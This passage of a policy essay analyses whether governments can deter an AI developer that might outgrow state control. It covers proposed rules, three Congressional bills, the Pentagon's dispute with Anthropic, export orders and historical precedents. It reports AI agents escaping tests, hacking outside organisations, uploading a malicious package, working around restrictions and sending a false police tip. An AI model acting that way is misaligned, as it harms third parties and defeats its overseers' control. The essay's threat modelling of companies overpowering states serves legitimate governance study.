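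All of these measures would take effect before any shift in power, but most would give a government knowledge rather than control. The plan leaves binding rules until later, and a developer that expects a takeoff lasting months also expects the legislature to act too late. Winter and Bullock favour one tool that partly addresses this problem, an "if-then" rule that would already be law but would apply only after a trigger, such as a model passing a dangerous-capability test. Because the rule would need no further vote, a developer would have to consider it when deciding whether to take a risk today.

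### Cotra's two requirements

Cotra proposes two rules for a developer that might overpower a state. The developer would have to sell any model it used internally to anyone who wanted to buy it. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. An outside party would have to verify that the developer followed both rules.

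The sales rule would prevent a developer from keeping its best models to itself. Its government and rivals could buy them too, which would make a decisive lead harder to build. But the rule would also give dangerous capabilities to anyone willing to pay. If a model could find weaknesses in most banking software, selling it on the day the developer's staff began to use it would leave no time to fix the software. Selling first to governments and vetted companies would reduce this danger, but would also weaken the protection that comes from everybody having access. A developer could also comply with the rule but charge so much that few customers could afford to run many copies.

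Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level as another way to prevent one company from dominating. But a closer race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe, and the sales rule might make the race closer.

The obedience rule would make the company's AI workforce behave more like human staff, some of whom would refuse to help defy a court. If the rule worked, it would lower *q* even for a developer far ahead of the government. Obeying the law differs from obeying the government, since a law-abiding model would also refuse an illegal order from a minister. Winter and Bullock suggest a similar requirement for the AI that governments themselves use.

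Both of Cotra's rules apply before a shift in power. They depend on verification, because a company could defeat either one with a single secret model, by withholding it from sale or training it without the obedience rule. Verification would therefore probably require evaluators embedded in the company and a record of what its chips were doing.

### The three bills in Congress

Three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

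| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | Who tests | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version published in November | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate in December | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, halting orders and limits on the growth of capabilities |

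The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, only seven weeks after the discussion draft. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The revised bill could block a dangerous model before it did harm, but without binding standards, a developer would find it hard to predict what conduct would lead to a block.

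Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Its licensing system is an early sanction, because a developer without approval loses sales immediately instead of facing a fine later. But the licence applies only to release, so a developer could use its best model internally and delay applying until it was far ahead.

The SAFE AI Act covers this case. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. If AI cannot take over the research, the fast takeoff the developer expects may never happen, and *q* falls even if the state's own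 strength does not change.

Other parts of the bill would apply only after harm had occurred. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties. A developer that expected to escape the state's authority would discount both, as it would any distant fine.

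Timing is the bill's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. A developer that assumed a continuous rate of 20 percent a year for passing beyond enforcement would put its chance of doing so during those 18 months at about 26 percent. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slow, now gives roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues on its present course. A published start date might also encourage a developer to hurry.

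The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of the three bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A US state could act sooner. In November a report commissioned by California's governor called for powers to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out its recommendations. Many leading developers have their headquarters in California, so its police and courts could reach them, but their data centres are often outside the state.

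### The danger of too strong a state

A state that no company could resist might be a danger to everyone else. Officials who can halt any model, read every internal message and imprison executives could use those powers to help a friendly company, punish a critic or stay in office. With obedient AI, they would need fewer people who might refuse to carry out their orders.

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because officials can misuse them, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. The SAFE AI Act and the California report accept that risk so that the government can act faster. The disagreement is partly about how soon a takeoff could come. If it is years away, a legislature can add emergency powers later, with better safeguards, but if it is months away, a government without those powers may have no way to act in time.

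Some of these instruments would help a government abuse its position much more than others. Evaluators who report to both the legislature and ministers give little new power to either. A halting order is more dangerous, but a law could require a judge to review it within days and make it expire unless the judge renewed it. These limits would also strengthen deterrence, because a company that expected fair treatment would have more reason to behave well and less reason to race beyond the government's reach.

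### Developers in other countries

A Chinese developer would learn nothing about its own government from even a perfectly convincing signal from Washington. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-run risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. An American developer could believe that its government will keep its authority and still argue that obeying would give the lead to a company that government can't control. That argument may persuade officials not to enforce the rules, even though it doesn't raise the developer's *q*.

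An American developer could also try to move abroad. Staff can emigrate and files can be sent across a border in minutes, but a large data centre cannot be moved, and few countries have enough spare chips and electricity to replace one. Control over chips is therefore harder to escape by moving than a fine is. It would become easier to escape once other countries could make equally good chips or developers needed fewer of them.

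Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither government can use it to check whether the other still has its own developers under control.

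## What governments have shown so far

In 2026 the American government barred Anthropic from military work and made it withdraw two new models within hours. It then signed a safety agreement with Anthropic and five other companies, but the agreement carries no penalties. When AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers, officials imposed no known sanction. Developers can learn a good deal from this about when officials are willing to act, but less about whether the state will still be able to act in 2030, because no developer today is strong enough to disobey.

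### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200m in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one of two major rulings on what followed.

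In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

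On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the label would treat Anthropic as dangerous while the Act would treat it as essential.

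Anthropic refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company under two laws.

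Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days, which suggests that it had come to depend on Claude more than the civilian agencies had. But Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, as Hegseth had pointed out to Anthropic. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

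The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed a designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding software flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Even a government that was trying to ban a leading company apparently found it hard to give up that company's best model.

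### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two federal courts on March 9 because each designation relied on a different law. The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted and whether Claude posed a risk.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
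| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Risk from Claude | No greater than from other AI models | Anthropic might design it to refuse authorised tasks |

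In California, Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no proper chance to respond. The government's entire justification was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

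The administration was divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" in early September, and that Michael replied a day later that the company was still a supply-chain risk. The second designation remained in force, and the appeals court in Washington upheld it three weeks later.

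That court's majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

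On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

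The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What other developers could learn from the dispute

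The dispute leaves little doubt that the administration was willing to hurt Anthropic, a leading American AI company, during a race with China. It acted within a day of the company's public refusal. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than any fine under American state AI law.

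It is much weaker evidence of capacity, because any large customer can stop buying from a supplier and press its partners to do the same. Even a government that was going to lose its authority in 2030 could have taken those steps in 2026. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, which would have been a better test because officials would have had to make an unwilling developer hand over a model on the government's terms.

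Anthropic responded by going to court, which makes sense only for a company that expects judges' orders to bind the Pentagon. The California court suspended the measures 27 days after Trump announced them, and the government appealed without asking for an emergency stay. Both the company and the executive accepted the court's authority, although the court also showed developers that officials need legal grounds to act.

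As a lesson about safety, the dispute probably did harm. Suppose a designation costs a company $2bn, and that the company faces a 50 percent chance of one if it keeps its limits on autonomous weapons and a 10 percent chance if it drops them. The threat then gives the company a reason worth

(0.5 − 0.1) × $2bn = $0.8bn

to drop the limits. This holds even for a developer that is certain the state will keep its authority for ever.

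The Pentagon has a serious case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A state that relies on a company's models needs to know what the company has trained them to do, and a hidden loyalty would be far more dangerous than an open restriction in a contract. But the government conceded that Claude is no more opaque than its competitors, so replacing it with another company's model does not solve the problem. If the government had made every supplier pass a test, developers would have learned more about its determination not to depend on software it can't check.

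### The June export order

Three months later another department acted against Anthropic, this time over a model's safeguards. On June 12, Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The company said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users, and Fable 5 was unavailable within hours of the letter.

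According to Anthropic, the restrictions were imposed because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to discover software vulnerabilities. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports this explanation, as well as Fable 5's return to general use on June 30. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations that the government had approved.

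Of the government's actions in 2026, this one comes closest to the kind of penalty that could deter a developer expecting to outgrow the state. It took effect the same day, before any developer could expect to be beyond the government's reach. It was probably expensive too. Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter was about $183m a day. If the order cost the company a tenth of that for 18 days, it lost about $330m, or 330 times California's maximum fine.

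The order also seems to have depended on Anthropic's conduct. Officials told Fox Business that the company had not taken their request to fix the problems seriously enough and could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that is true, other developers had a reason to respond quickly the next time officials raised a concern. But the officials were defending their own decision, and a general complaint about a company's attitude gives competitors little idea of how to avoid the same order.

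A court might reject the legal basis for Lutnick's action. He used export law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, to control who could use a model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and reports that it raises questions about whether the government has such a power.

Anthropic also carried out the order itself. Nobody had to disconnect a data centre, so officials never found out how well they could enforce the order against a company that refused. Because the letter restricted only foreign nationals, Anthropic's American staff could apparently go on using both models. A developer trying to build a secret lead would lose customers and the help of its foreign staff under such an order, but it could continue its research.

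### The June executive order and the White House accord

Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order letting the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and officials were still working out the details at the start of July. According to Fox Business, officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test.

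On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the government. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported the partial return of Mythos the same day. OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival's models off the market, so it may have thought that refusing would bring an export order against its own model. A voluntary scheme can work quite well under that kind of threat, but only while developers believe the government could compel them. A developer that expected to be able to defy an export order could also refuse the request.

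The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, has less backing. It calls for four layers of control. A company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor would assess the same controls, and a committee of the company's board would receive all their reports and make sure problems were fixed. Mascellino also reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

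The accord specifies no penalty and no enforcer. The outside auditor's reports go to the company's own board, so officials might never learn of a failure. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations, which leaves officials room to change course.

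A developer could reasonably conclude from the accord that the administration would rather not punish anyone for weak safety controls. That would lower the developer's estimate of *p*, the chance of punishment, without changing its estimate of *q*.

### Intrusions by AI agents

The accord followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly got into other people's systems. In July, agents escaped from an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta admitted to a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September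 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by federal agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July a small Claude model also sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

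No federal agency appears to have fined a developer or issued an order against one over any of these intrusions. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to them. It asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. On the day of the signing, Basu adds, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

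A gap in the law may be part of the explanation. The main federal anti-hacking statute punishes intentional break-ins, and the developers can say they didn't intend one. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would close this gap. But in June, when the administration wanted a legal route badly enough, it stretched export law to find one. Unwillingness therefore seems a better explanation than inability.

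The effect on deterrence could still be large. If a developer decided after this summer that its chance of punishment was 10 percent instead of 20, its expected penalty in the earlier example would fall from $2bn to $1bn. A *q* of 0.5 would have the same effect. A low *p* is much simpler to remedy than a low *q*, though, because officials could raise *p* again by punishing the next serious intrusion.

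### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

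The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had already responded. On December 2 it urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

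This is the clearest case so far of developers knowing something important to national security before governments did. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the Americans. Governments can therefore still check such a result, but they had to wait for the companies to share it. Neither company has said how long it waited before doing so. Evaluators embedded in the companies could have told officials sooner.

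A developer preparing to defy its government would have had good reason to keep such a weakness secret. Both companies reported theirs, which counts against the idea that either is currently trying to outgrow the state. But they found the weaknesses at about the same time, so neither could have expected to keep the advantage for long. Secrecy would have been more tempting to a single company far ahead of the others. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

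A developer can learn little about the state's capacity from the reported request. The agency asked for a pause, but no one has reported that it ordered one. It may have had no legal power to stop research inside a private company, or it may have expected the companies to cooperate. The companies may also have paused some of the work without announcing it. If they refused and faced no consequences, they have learned that they can refuse such a request.

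### Ant Group

China acted more forcefully against a powerful technology company in 2020. That October Jack Ma, the founder of the payments and lending company Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulators for holding back innovation. Ant was about to raise more than $34bn in what would have been the largest share sale in history. The authorities suspended the sale on November 3, two days before trading was due to begin.

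Regulators then made Ant reorganise under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023, and regulators fined it about $1bn in July. A share buyback that month valued Ant at roughly $79bn, about a quarter of what investors had expected it to be worth in 2020.

The authorities had ample capacity and will. Their official concern was that Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while leaving most of the risk with banks. As with Anthropic, it is hard to separate the official concern from punishment for criticism. Chinese AI developers have probably concluded that they should not embarrass the government, but it is less clear whether they learned anything about managing risk.

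Ant needed its regulators' permission for almost everything it did, including selling shares, lending money and moving payments through the banking system, and the regulators did not need Ant's technology to do their own work. An AI developer that already has its chips can train and use a model internally without comparable permissions, and its government may be one of its customers. China's success with Ant is therefore better evidence about licensed companies than about a developer that uses its best systems only internally.

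### The East India Company

The East India Company came much closer to outgrowing the state. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal in battle, from 1765 it collected the province's taxes, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men. So a company has overpowered a state before, though it remained subject to Britain, its home state.

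The British government tightened its control of the East India Company over several generations. In 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it money and passed the first major law regulating its rule in India. An Act of 1784 put the company's political decisions under a board of ministers. When its charter came up for renewal in 1813, Parliament ended its monopoly of Indian trade, and at the 1833 renewal it ended the company's remaining commercial business. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories.

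For much of that time, the main obstacle was Parliament's reluctance to act. Many members held shares in the company or had made fortunes in its service, and a 1783 bill to put the company under parliamentary commissioners failed in the House of Lords. Prosecuting individuals was also slow. The impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, the company's former governor-general, opened in 1788 and ended in 1795 with his acquittal.

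These delays were safe for Britain because the company's army was months away by sea, while its directors and most of its shareholders lived within reach of British courts. The company also relied on British officers, and on the Royal Navy to protect its ships. An American AI developer has its offices and many of its data centres in the United States, so the police can reach them more easily than Parliament could reach Bengal. But the developer could use its cyberweapons there too, and it might need far fewer people whose loyalties could be divided. The largest difference is time. Parliament took 85 years to get from its first regulating Act to direct rule, and it could wait up to twenty years for a charter to expire, but a takeoff lasting months would be over long before the first renewal.
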